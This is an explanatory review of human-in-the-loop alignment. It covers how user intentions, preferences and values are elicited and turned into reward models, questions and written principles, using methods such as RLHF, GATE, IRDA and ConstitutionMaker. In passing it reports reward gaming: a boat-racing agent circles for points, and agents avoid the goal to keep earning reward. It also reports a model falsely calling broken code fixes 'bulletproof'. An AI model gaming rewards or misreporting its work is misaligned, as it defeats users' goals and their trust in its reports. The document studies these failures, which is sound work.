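# Human-in-the-loop alignment of AI models with users' intentions, preferences and values

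## What users are asked for and where they enter a model's training

Human-in-the-loop alignment means shaping an AI model's behaviour using what people say they want from it and how they react to what it does. Most of these people are non-expert users, who have no training in machine learning but may know a great deal about the task. A teacher, for example, can describe good tutoring and recognise bad tutoring. Using this knowledge to change a model requires a procedure for getting people to express it, which researchers call elicitation, and a way to train the model on the result. Depending on the procedure, users may describe the task, choose between two outputs or state a standing rule. Their answers may conflict, even when one person gives them all within a few hours.

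### Intentions, preferences and values

Suppose a teacher wants a chatbot that helps her class with maths homework without giving the answers away. This is her intention, which is what a user wants a model to do in a given task. A developer shows her two replies to a pupil stuck on a fractions problem and asks which is better. Her choice of one output over the other is a preference. Her values are the lasting standards by which she judges behaviour, such as honesty with children and respect for their effort, and she would apply them to a colleague as readily as to a chatbot.

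A user's intentions, preferences and values can conflict. Suppose a teacher wants a tutoring model to give pupils hints rather than answers. She compares two replies, one that asks the pupil a leading question and one that walks him through the whole calculation, warmly and clearly. Reading fast at the end of a school day, she picks the second because it explains better, even though it goes against her intention. A model that learns from enough such picks will give answers away. Her intention can also conflict with her values. Suppose a pupil who is close to tears after four attempts asks whether his last answer was right, and it was. A tutor that follows her intention as she phrased it will avoid the question with another hint, but her own standard of honesty requires a plain yes.

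Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, set out these differences for AI in general and found a weakness in every candidate target. Following instructions literally can defeat their purpose. For example, developers trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. Intentions can rest on bad information or aim at harm. People can prefer things that hurt them, and those who have long gone without may learn to want less. Preferences are also hard to infer, because many different goals fit the same observed choice. The teacher's pick could reflect a liking for clear explanations, a liking for long replies, or a wish that pupils simply get the answer. Gabriel favours principles grounded in values, but that leaves open which values to use and who chooses them.

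It also does not define values in a way that lets anyone collect them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition as too vague to work with and offers a narrower one, in which values are the criteria a person uses in choosing, excluding those that are only a means to something else. The practical advantage is that an interviewer can ask the teacher about a day when she did tell a pupil the answer, and what she was paying attention to when she decided.

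Researchers seldom keep the terms apart. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% let preferences stand in for them. The review is cited in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which presents a questionnaire on whether users feel that a system acts on their values. The 79% figure is uncertain. Two people read each paper and agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined values, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.22. They agreed more often on whether preferences stood in for values (85.5%, kappa 0.47). However, the sample came from papers citing four well-known ones, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so it probably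 leaned towards preferences from the start.

Two other reviews support the general complaint. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers from a separate search and found that definitions of value alignment varied, were often shallow and were sometimes missing. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed over 400 papers and report that researchers often use the terms "intentions", "preferences", "instructions" and "values" interchangeably.

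Preferences are still worth collecting because choosing between two replies takes seconds, and people can choose even when they can't write down the rule they are using. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to developers treating these choices as an adequate picture of what people value. They argue that a ranking drops the meaning of a value and assumes that a person can weigh all her values on one scale. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further and doubt that the recorded answers are always preferences, since people answer questions on which they have no opinion or make one up on the spot. In their analysis, removing the most inconsistent raters from existing data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

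### How a person's feedback reaches a model

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of human writing. This stage, called pre-training, sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a model with no further training tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including bad ones.

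The lightest way to change a model's behaviour is a system prompt, a standing text that a developer or user places before every conversation, such as "You are a maths tutor. Never state the final answer." This leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, usually on examples. A teacher might write example replies herself or supply preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one she preferred.

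A few hundred pairs cannot cover everything pupils will type, so developers often train a second model to generalise from them. This reward model scores outputs by how well they fit what people asked for. In the usual version, two scores *r*(A) and *r*(B) give the probability that a person prefers reply A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

The reward model predicts that the person is equally likely to pick either reply when their scores are equal, and that the person picks A about 88% of the time when A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. It can then score replies that no person has read, and the developers fine-tune the language model, by trial and error, to produce replies that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference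 optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs to achieve a similar result without a separate reward model.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades outputs in place of a person. A developer gives it a standard, for instance that the reply must not reveal the answer, and it marks thousands of replies in the time the teacher needs for a few. Its verdicts can shift with the order and length of the replies it compares, as Hegemann and colleagues note. The reward model and the judge both stand in for the teacher, and a model can score well with either without giving her what she wants.

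### Where a user can act

Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, divide the work between a user and an AI system into three stages. They build on Donald Norman's old observation that software users have two gaps to cross: working out how to tell the system what to do, and working out what it has done. A language model opens a third gap between these, because the user describes an outcome and the model chooses how to reach it, whereas the user of a word processor picks each operation. The three stages are specification alignment, which is agreement on what the system should do; process alignment, which is agreement on how it should do it; and evaluation alignment, which is helping the user check the result and, where possible, understand it. For example, when a user asks for a to-do list app, the assistant first describes the app it thinks the user wants, then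 states which code libraries it will use, and finally runs the code in a safe environment so that the user can see whether it works.

Terry and colleagues describe how people use a model whose weights stay fixed, steering it one request at a time. The same stages occur when someone trains a model on a user's input, and the user, as the model's teacher, has a task at each stage.

| Stage | In one conversation | In training the tutor |
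|---|---|---|
| Specification: what should it do? | She asks for hints only, and corrects the tutor if it restates her request wrongly | She answers questions about hard cases, writes rules, or chooses between replies |
| Process: how should it do it? | She tells it to follow the textbook's method | She decides which pupil chats may serve as training data and strikes out examples that misread her |
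| Evaluation: did it do it? | She reads the reply and checks it | She sets test questions, grades the trained tutor, and asks for another round |

Users have the least input into training at the stage in the middle row, because most decisions there, such as how many passes to make over the data and how much to change the weights, require knowledge that non-experts lack. Most of their influence comes at the stages in the first and last rows.

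In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton (2026) argue that the stages need to repeat for as long as the system is in use. In the standard pipeline, developers collect feedback, train once and release the model. Long and Chilton criticise this because people may not know what they want until they see what the system produces. They add two stages, one in which the system adapts to the user over time and one in which the user adjusts her expectations of the system. Adaptation can go wrong without anyone noticing, as when a traveller tells a booking agent that a less convenient airport is fine if it saves $100. The agent stores the remark, the traveller keeps accepting the result, and a concession for one trip becomes a permanent rule. This is a position paper and the traveller is invented, but research from well before chatbots had shown that users change their aims as they watch a system learn.

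### From users who corrected classifiers to paid raters

That research began in the early 2000s. *Interactive machine learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) described Crayons, a tool that let people who knew nothing about machine learning train a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. The user painted strokes over an image to mark some pixels as foreground and others as background. The classifier updated at once and displayed its new division of the image, so the same person who gave the feedback saw its effect and could paint again wherever the classifier was wrong, such as around the edges of a hand.

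*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) contrasts interactive systems with the ordinary practice of the time. In one project, specialists grouped protein structures by computer, took the result to a meeting with biochemists, noted their objections ("these two should not be in the same cluster"), and adjusted the settings before the next meeting. Interactive systems replaced these meetings with small, immediate updates. The systems also influenced their users. Students who used the Wekinator, a system for building musical instruments that respond to gestures, learned to give it cleaner examples, and some changed their goals to suit what it could learn. A professional cellist training it to recognise her bowing discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

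The same studies also showed that people use a feedback channel for purposes its designers did not foresee, a problem that persists. Thomaz and Breazeal asked people to train a simulated cook by rewarding or punishing what it had just done. Participants rewarded objects that they wanted it to pick up next, although they had been told that they could not direct its actions. They also gave far more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone later confirmed this tendency and found that many agents that maximized long-term reward learned to avoid the goal their teachers were leading them to, because reaching it would end the task and the rewards. The algorithm treated the extra reward as information about the goal, even though the teachers were clear about what they wanted.

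In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train agents to play video games. They showed a person two short clips of an agent's play at a time and asked which looked better. Others later applied the method to text, first for summaries and then, in 2022, for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT. By then developers were hiring people to make the comparisons, because a general assistant has no single user to consult and they needed many thousands of comparisons before release.

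Coyne quotes InstructGPT's developers as writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the raters' instructions, settled doubtful cases in a chat room, and marked down job applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic's team mostly let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not select them for agreement. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time for, giving evidence about some fact or a community's views, and deciding with some authority as a representative of the public. In all three, the rater speaks for others. The teacher training her own tutor fits none of these roles, because she has a say as the person the tutor works for. If she asked three colleagues to rate replies on her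 behalf, they would be in the first role, with her in the designers' place.

Records of whose judgement a published model reflects are poor. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers they reviewed named no group of people whose values the model should follow. Only 29 of the 94 gave the number of raters, though the reviewers' agreement on this item was barely better than chance. Many developers have since moved a step further from the user by having a language model compare responses instead of people, a trend Smart and colleagues call "alignment without humans". Coyne reports that this costs much less than human feedback and does about as well or better on benchmarks.

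### Cases the user did not supply

A model that reproduces its user's feedback perfectly may still misunderstand the reasons behind it. Hegemann and colleagues imagine an assistant that answers a lecturer's email while she is away. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The lecturer has turned down such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal that cites her rules and is consistent with every precedent it has. She would have granted the extension, because in an emergency this serious, care for the student mattered more to her than the rule.

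The useful test of a trained model is whether it behaves as the individual user meant on cases that user did not supply. The standard is that user's own judgement, which neither an average over raters nor an LLM judge's score can replace. The cases must be new because a model can match the user's examples by copying them.

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 people who were not programmers to build personal filters for unwanted YouTube comments. Each participant first labelled 100 comments on political topics that the researchers had picked, and these labels were later used to measure the accuracy of that participant's filters. Participants then built a filter in three ways (labelling examples, writing rules, and writing a prompt for a language model), with up to 15 minutes for each. When they worked by prompting, the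 filter's accuracy often stopped improving within the first five minutes, however long they kept refining it, which a satisfaction survey could have missed.

Wang and colleagues warn that people may label inconsistently as their preferences evolve, so a mismatch with such a key can mean either that the model failed or that its user changed her mind. The teacher should get a batch of unfamiliar pupil messages, including one from the boy close to tears, and say how a good tutor would reply before she reads her model's replies. Otherwise she may read a fluent answer and come to believe it was what she had wanted.

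## Drawing out what a user wants through questions and dialogue

The obvious way to learn what a user wants, asking her once in writing before training starts, can give an incomplete answer. The teacher might write that the tutor should give hints, never answers, and stay encouraging. She may leave out rules she firmly holds, such as accepting a correct answer reached by an unusual method, because nothing reminded her of them. On other matters, she has no view yet. If nobody has asked her whether a tutor should tell a pupil that the worksheet contains a mistake, she will work out an answer when the question comes up, and the wording of the question may affect what she decides.

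### Preferences that form while people answer

Psychologists call this process preference construction. Ghafouri and colleagues take the idea from Paul Slovic, who argued that people build a preference when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment, rather than consulting a complete ranking of options in their heads. This would explain why a person may choose A over B yet rate B higher on a scale. It would also explain why "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices, although they carry the same information.

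Developers can still train on constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues count a rater who would choose A over B in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference for A. In the other 25%, the rater may be giving different weight to legitimate considerations. But a developer who asks only once cannot tell this rater from one who would choose A every time.

Algorithms that learn from comparisons of an agent's behaviour assume some rule by which people compare. One common assumption is that people prefer the stretch of behaviour that collected more reward. Another is that they prefer the stretch with the better decisions, even if the agent was unlucky. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that rewording the question moved participants' answers towards whichever rule the new wording favoured. The researchers recommend this as a way to make human answers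 fit the algorithm, but it also means that two developers could ask the same users about the same behaviour and get different preferences.

### Written requests, labelled examples and generated questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared three ways of finding out what a person wants: having her write a description, having her label examples, and having a language model ask her questions. They call the third method generative active task elicitation (GATE). The model writes each question after reading all the earlier questions and answers, so it can follow up on a vague reply or raise a new subject.

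A good method should demand little of the user and still let a model predict her judgements. Li and colleagues express this as a quantity to minimise:

α · C(*s*) + β · A(*f*, *f̂*(*s*))

Here *s* is everything the person supplied, such as her description or her answers, and C(*s*) is the time or typing this took her. Her own judgements are *f*, the model's predictions of them from *s* are *f̂*(*s*), and A is the distance between the two. The weights α and β set the trade-off between accuracy and effort. Because everyone had up to five minutes, the experiments compared the methods on accuracy.

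Each of the 388 participants used one method for one task, conveying which online articles they would like to read, when they think it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what they think a well-formed email address looks like. Participants then judged new cases: 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread, or 54 possible addresses. GPT-4 predicted those judgements, without any fine-tuning, using only what the participant had supplied in the five minutes.

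Depending on the version of GATE, GPT-4 invented cases for the participant to label, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended questions. In one excerpt printed in the preprint of the same paper (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), a yes-or-no question was whether it is ethical to steal bread if you can afford it but the store is closed. The participant said no, because of the damage to the store. Few people would think of a closed store while writing a paragraph on the ethics of theft.

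The score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer. If the model put the chance of a "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when the participant said no. The researchers added up the improvement measured after each of the five minutes, which favours methods that learn early. On this measure, open-ended questions beat written descriptions for articles and email addresses and roughly matched them for bread. They also beat labelled examples, which the researchers could test only on articles because the other tasks had no ready stock of examples. According to the preprint, GATE beat written descriptions in seven of ten comparisons. By the end of the five minutes, its lead was often too small to be statistically significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning faster, and accuracy levelled off after a while.

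Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so. They also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. Those who wrote about their taste in articles rated their coverage of it 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterward. In the bread task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. In the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with written descriptions than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk but later accepted one ending in .edu.

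Questioning can also fail when a user answers carelessly or the model gets stuck on one topic. One participant said that an email address need not contain a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted an ordinary address that had one. The slip didn't affect GPT-4's prediction, but the newer GPT-4o applied the earlier answer literally and predicted that the participant would reject the address. In a trial with Mixtral, an open-weight model, a participant who mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction got more than ten questions about it. When he asked to talk about running instead, the next question was about running as preparation for an emergency. Li and colleagues had also tried unrestricted conversation, but the model repeated itself or lost track of the task, so they limited it to one type of question at a time.

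### Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), a system that builds a reward model for an individual user. Unlike GATE, IRDA proposes what the user's views might be, so that users reconsider their standards while they explain them.

Their main example is a simple simulated orchard, a grid of 36 squares divided among four agents. The blue agent earns rewards for picking apples and nothing for collecting garbage, and it can wander into its neighbours' quarters. The user wants it to behave respectfully, and the system finds out what she means by that in five steps.

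1. **It picks varied examples.** The system starts from a large pool of runs, each a record of the agent's moves. It turns every run into a list of numbers and sorts the runs into *k* clusters, so that the runs in a cluster lie as close as possible to the cluster's average. From each cluster it takes the run nearest the average. The user then sees a few different kinds of behaviour instead of many near-copies of the commonest kind.

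2. **It collects critiques.** For each example the user says in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful, and why.

3. **It proposes features.** A language model reads the critiques and guesses which features of the behaviour the user is relying on, for instance whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It adds others that she could consider, such as whether the agent picks up garbage or takes other agents' apples.

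4. **It lets the user revise.** She says whether the guess is right and whether the other features matter to her. If her idea of respect has changed, she can go back and critique the examples again.

5. **It asks about the least certain case.** The language model now reads the whole conversation and judges a separate pool of runs. For each run it gives a probability *p*₁ that the user would call the behaviour respectful and *p*₀ that she would call it disrespectful. The system computes the uncertainty

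*U* = 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₀|

and asks her about the run with the highest value.

Suppose that in one run the agent enters a neighbour's orchard to clear away garbage, and the model gives 0.55 to "respectful" and 0.45 to "disrespectful". The difference is 0.10, so *U* is 0.90. In another run the agent stays at home and picks its own apples, and the model gives 0.95 and 0.05. The difference is 0.90, so *U* is 0.10. The system asks the user about the first run, adds the user's explanation to the conversation, and computes *U* again for the remaining runs. It stops when every value is below a chosen threshold. Wang et al. (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, also choose questions to reduce uncertainty. They do this by simulating the answers a person might give, and they tried the method on opinion polls and student assessment.

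This rule spares the user questions whose answers the model can already predict. However, *U* measures the model's uncertainty, so it is a poor guide when the model is confidently wrong. If the model gives 0.95 to "respectful" for an agent that trails a neighbour around the grid, *U* is 0.10 and the user will probably never be asked about that run, even if she finds it menacing. Proposing features in step 3 helps somewhat, since one of them may raise the issue. The finished reward model also discards uncertainty. It gives a reward of 1 whenever *p*₁ is larger than *p*₀ and 0 otherwise, so a run at 0.55 gets the same reward as a run at 0.95.

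### What the two studies found

Blair and colleagues tested the system with 21 people in the orchard scenario and nine people who decided what a self-driving car should do when every option harms someone. All came from the University of Waterloo, and most of the orchard group had little familiarity with reinforcement learning. To save time, each person could review the examples only once and answer only one round of questions about uncertain cases. Everyone then labelled the same 50 new cases.

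The researchers set aside 20 of these labels for testing. They trained small neural networks on the other 30, some on one person's labels and some on everyone's. They also built a reward model from what participants had said about the examples, without the reflective exchange. For the orchard, they report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on respectful cases and the accuracy on disrespectful cases. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores 50%.

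| Method | Orchard, 21 people (balanced accuracy) | Self-driving car, 9 people (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Critiques without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Small network, 30 labels from one person | 59% | 79% |
| Small network, 30 labels from each person, pooled | 48% | 77% |

In the orchard study, the reflective dialogue scored nine percentage points higher than critiques alone (95% confidence interval 5 to 13). The 12-point gain in the car study is much less certain (interval 4 to 27). Even 68% accuracy is modest, since it means misjudging about a third of cases when both kinds of case are weighted equally.

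The pooled network did no better than chance in the orchard, although it had 630 labels to learn from. People meant different things by respect. The researchers found 12 features in the participants' explanations, and only one pair of participants used the same set. One person cared only about whether the agent stayed in its quarter, while three others used seven features each. Some judged by the order of events, for example whether the agent cleared garbage before taking apples, or whether a neighbour had intruded first. A model that processes each moment separately would miss these distinctions.

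It is less clear that reflection caused the gain. The full system had more of each person's own words to work with, which might have helped even without reflection. In an earlier and longer account of the same studies, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) say that they trained only reward models, not agents, and point to previous work in which agents were about as accurate as their reward models. The percentages therefore measure how well a reward model predicts a user's verdicts, not how an agent trained on its scores would behave.

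### When a dialogue is worth its cost

The dialogue took about 16 minutes on average in the orchard and about 18 with the car. At the participants' average pace, 30 labels took around eight minutes in the orchard and seven with the car. The dialogue predicted people's judgements better than labelling did in the orchard but worse with the car, where it scored 65% and labelling scored 79%.

The car dilemmas were easier to learn from labels because participants agreed with one another more, and most cared about the same features, such as the number of deaths and whether pedestrians were obeying the law. The network also received each case as 26 numbers describing its features, so nobody had to identify the relevant ones. When the researchers instead gave pictures of the scenes to another kind of network, accuracy with one person's labels fell to 67%, about the same as with the dialogue. Pooling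 everyone's labels brought it back up to 77%.

A dialogue is therefore worth the time when people understand a standard differently, examples are scarce, and nobody knows in advance which features matter. "Be respectful to struggling pupils" is one such standard. A batch of labels would be enough for "never state the final answer", because the teacher and her colleagues would mark the same replies wrong.

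Using a large language model as the reward model also quickly becomes too expensive, because training an agent can take millions of steps and the model has to score each one. Blair and colleagues suggest having the language model write the user's standard as a short program, which is cheaper to run but less flexible.

People also differ in how much questioning they want. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) reports that users' responses to being questioned varied more between people than between tasks. With experience, participants began to form preferences about how the system should question them. Only three people took part in the follow-up over several days, so it is weak evidence of how such preferences develop.

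### Whether the system's suggestions plant preferences

A system that tells people what they might care about could end up learning its own suggestions. In interviews after the orchard study, at least five of the 21 participants said the proposed features made them rethink or clarify their definition of respect. Two said the suggestions helped them narrow it down, and two said they came to think about respect in ways they had not considered. Another participant heard the suggestions and kept the original definition. Seven of the 21 went back to critique the examples again.

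Blair and colleagues see this change as refinement. Many participants began with a simple idea, such as staying within one's own boundaries, and then saw examples that it handled badly. Some of the change came from the examples, which any labelling task would also have shown them. The car study gives further support, because only one of the nine participants went back to the examples and some said their rules had stayed the same throughout. The dialogue still improved the predictions, so it probably helped people explain views they already had.

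However, the accuracy figures cannot rule out that the suggestions planted new concerns, because participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue. If a suggestion had planted a concern with garbage, that concern would have appeared both in the conversation that the reward model read and in the labels that the researchers used to grade it. The full system would have scored well, while the version built only from critiques made before the suggestions would have missed the new concern. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that satisfying people's expressed preferences cannot show whether a system respected their agency or shaped what they came to want.

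Li and colleagues looked for such a shift in GATE. For each test case, they compared the share of "yes" answers between people the model had questioned and people who had only written a description. The shares were about the same. This suggests that plain questions don't cause a large overall shift, but the result may not carry over to a system that proposes reasons. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions.

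In step 3, the system could mislead the user when it tells her what her reason seems to be. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap what a person chose for what she rejected, and many people fail to notice and then justify a choice they never made. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applies this research to the feedback that developers use for training. It reports that in earlier experiments, manipulated choices between faces carried over into later choices, and secretly reversed political answers shifted voting intentions. A user who accepts a wrong guess about her reasons might likewise start judging by it. Collecting more answers would not fix this, because errors caused by the wording or the setting push answers in the same direction and so do not average out.

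To test directly whether suggestions influence users' labels, researchers could give randomly chosen groups different suggestions and check whether each group's later labels follow the suggestions it received. Neither of the two studies did this. As a simpler precaution, a developer can have the user judge the same cases before and after the dialogue. If a judgment changes, the user can say whether she now sees the case better or was merely going along with the suggestion. Grading outputs can also change people's standards without any suggestion, an effect called criteria drift.

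### Questions about tasks the user does not fully understand

The participants in these studies could judge every case put to them, but someone who wants a website built may not know what decisions it involves, let alone which option to choose. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) breaks such a task into a tree of small questions. A request such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform" leads to five branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements, business rules and user experience. Each branch divides into narrower topics. For each topic, the system mostly asks the user to choose between options or rank them, then summarises what it has learned and revises the rest of the tree to fit. At the end, it writes a requirements document for the programmers or AI model that will write the code.

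The user can also answer that she doesn't care or doesn't know, and the system then learns that she doesn't want to make the decision or can't. In an ordinary comparison, the system would record an arbitrary pick as a preference.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 37 cases derived from real websites. For each case, a language model wrote a detailed requirements document to represent what the user really wanted. Another model played a non-expert user with these requirements in mind and answered the system's questions. An LLM judge then counted how many of the original requirements appeared in the document the system produced.

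With GPT-5, tree-structured questions recovered 67% of the requirements, compared with 50% for ordinary conversation and 48% for a coding assistant that asked nothing. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 55%, 36% and 46%. The paper's headline improvement of 54% is the relative gain over ordinary conversation with Gemini; the gain over the assistant that asked nothing was about 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tree-structured questions recovered only slightly more than that assistant, 62% against 60%. Ordinary conversation did worse than asking nothing with both Gemini and Claude, so asking more questions does not help unless they are well organised. In tests on two of the five branches, closed questions alone brought a moderate improvement, and carrying earlier answers through the tree added more.

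The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, using the simulated users' reactions. They penalised it for each question that the users answered with "don't care". With GPT-5 writing the documents, this training raised the average score only from 61.6% to 62.9%. The score reached 65.9% when training also rewarded progress towards the target document. The trained model needed fewer rounds of questions, which a busy user might value more than the extra accuracy.

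These results show that a tree of questions can draw out a detailed intention the user already has, but not that it helps people form one, because the simulated user knew the answers from the start. The study with a real person had the same limit, because its one participant, a non-expert, worked through ten cases from requirements that the researchers supplied. The documents improved as the questioning went on, but the participant never had to decide what they wanted. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the method can amplify an early misunderstanding, since each answer shapes the questions that follow. If the system wrongly assumed that the teacher wanted a tutor for exam practice, it might ask the next twenty questions about timers and mark schemes.

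### Starting from what went wrong

All these methods put cases or questions to the user. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) started instead with incidents from people's own work. They asked 12 researchers who used language models as research assistants to keep a diary of moments when a response did not fit the situation. For each one, the participants noted what they had asked for and why, where the response went wrong, what they did about it, and how it ended.

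Two weeks later they met in small groups for about three hours. Each participant described what had happened, explained why it mattered, and then identified the value at stake. The organisers defined values as principles, commitments and qualities that matter in a person's work, and excluded matters of taste, such as liking blue better than brown. They offered no list of values, to avoid suggesting answers. This was a sensible precaution, though participants can still suggest values to one another in a group discussion.

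One participant had asked ChatGPT for advice on protecting interviewees from distress. It suggested that leaving out people in a mental health crisis would make the study less true to their lived experience. Another had asked for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. A third complained that the model kept calling its code fixes "bulletproof" when they didn't work. Participants connected such incidents with scientific integrity, reliability, nuance, human care and respect. One group found that its values could conflict, since making a model's answers more reliable could make using it less sustainable.

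Unlike an abstract statement such as "be respectful", a diary entry contains the request, the bad response and the user's objection, so a developer can see what the value requires in at least one case. The teacher could record the evening when the tutor answered a pupil's fifth attempt with another cheerful hint, and work out that she minded because it ignored his distress. But a diary reveals only the values that a model has violated. If the tutor has never lied to a pupil, honesty may not appear in the diary, and further training could make the tutor less honest without anyone having recorded honesty as a value. Some participants had no misalignment to report.

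Arzberger and colleagues recruited the participants through their own academic networks, and they trained no model on what the workshops produced. Still, several groups arrived at an answer that the other methods leave little room for. They treated not using the model as a legitimate response when its behaviour conflicted with their ethical commitments or their care for the people they studied. A teacher might likewise decide that a pupil in tears should talk to her rather than to any version of the tutor, which she couldn't express by comparing two tutoring replies.

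## Turning a user's reactions into written rules

A teacher who tells a chatbot to stop giving a pupil the answers usually gets a better reply next time. The correction lasts only for that conversation, so she has to repeat it for the next pupil. To make it last, someone has to turn it into a principle, a written rule that the model receives in every conversation or that developers use in training. This is difficult because a reaction like "I don't like this answer" doesn't show what was wrong or when else it would matter.

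### From a reaction to a principle

For *ConstitutionMaker*, Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) first watched two designers and six software engineers at a large technology company spend 25 minutes writing principles for chatbots of their choice. Most of the chatbots' replies were passable, so participants found it hard to imagine better ones. When they objected to a reply, they had to put the objection into words and then turn it into an instruction. For example, a complaint that the chatbot hadn't introduced itself had to be rewritten as an instruction to do so at the start of the conversation. Principles generally worked better when they specified both what should happen and when.

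The researchers collected 79 principles. Some, such as "Limit responses to 20 words", applied at every turn. Others applied only under a condition, which could depend on the user's latest message, the whole conversation or what the chatbot was about to do. For example, one food recommender had to suggest a different cuisine if the user mentioned what they had eaten the night before. A model can follow a conditional principle only if it detects that the condition has been met.

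The tool that Petridis and colleagues then built shows the user three candidate replies at every turn so that she can compare them. She can praise, criticise or rewrite a reply. If she praises or criticises it, a language model suggests three possible reasons, and she picks one or types her own. The model then uses the reason and the conversation so far to write a principle. For example, if she complains that a music chatbot did not ask about her preferences, the model might write an instruction to ask which genres or artists the user listens to before recommending anything. If she rewrites the reply, the model bases the principle on how her version differs from the original.

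The user can edit the result, which the tool adds to the chatbot's prompt. She can then rewind the conversation and see whether new replies follow it. Developers could also train a model on the principles, although it might not follow them.

Fourteen professionals from a large technology company tested ConstitutionMaker. All had written prompts before and some were software engineers or data scientists, so they had more relevant experience than most non-expert users. Each spent 20 minutes with the tool and 20 with a stripped-down version that showed one reply at a time and left them to write the principles themselves. They worked with two chatbots, one for planning holidays and one for planning meals.

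Twelve of the 14 participants preferred ConstitutionMaker. They wrote an average of 6.78 principles per chatbot with it and 4.42 without it. On seven-point scales, they rated how well their principles guided the chatbot at 5.79 with the tool and 4.0 without it, and their mental effort at 3.0 with it and 5.21 without it. These ratings are subjective, and the researchers did not test the finished chatbots on new conversations to see whether they behaved as the participants intended.

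Participants wrote 95 principles with ConstitutionMaker, 40 of them from praise, more than from any other kind of feedback. With a stripped-down version of the tool, people mostly wrote rules after something had gone wrong. Comparing replies in the full version let participants notice what the chatbot did well only some of the time. One participant, planning a trip with young children, saw that only one of three replies mentioned which hikes would suit the children. She praised that reply and turned her praise into a principle that the chatbot should take account of what the user has already said.

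In 37 of the 40 cases of praise, however, participants picked a reason that the model had written. When they criticised a reply, they wrote their own reason in 20 of 28 cases. As in the dialogues about respectful behaviour, people may adopt a reason because it is offered to them. One participant disliked a reply that named only the pizzeria with the best thin crust, but "didn't have a concrete reason why yet". He chose the suggestion that the reply should have covered the other pizzerias too, and it became a rule for every question of that kind. The omission may have been what bothered him, or the suggestion may only have sounded plausible. Retesting shows whether the chatbot follows the rule, but not whether the rule captures his objection.

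Some principles were too vague to change anything. A participant using the stripped-down version wrote "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences", but wanted the chatbot to ask about preferences and allergies before planning a meal. ConstitutionMaker occasionally produced principles that were too specific. When one participant praised the holiday chatbot for asking about his budget, the tool generated "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options", and the chatbot then asked only about the budget.

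Principles could also conflict. A participant who wanted more hotels to choose from wrote a rule requiring at least ten recommendations. Later he wanted a decision and wrote a rule requiring exactly one. The chatbot alternated between the two. Another participant suggested going through a whole conversation before writing any rules. Doing so might have shown that the two requests belonged to different stages of planning.

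*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) similarly turns recorded chats into rules. A language model reads a user's request, the first reply and the user's follow-up, then lists rules that would help it answer the request better. A rule drawn from one exchange may be too narrow, like the rule about budgets.

### One rule for the homework tutor

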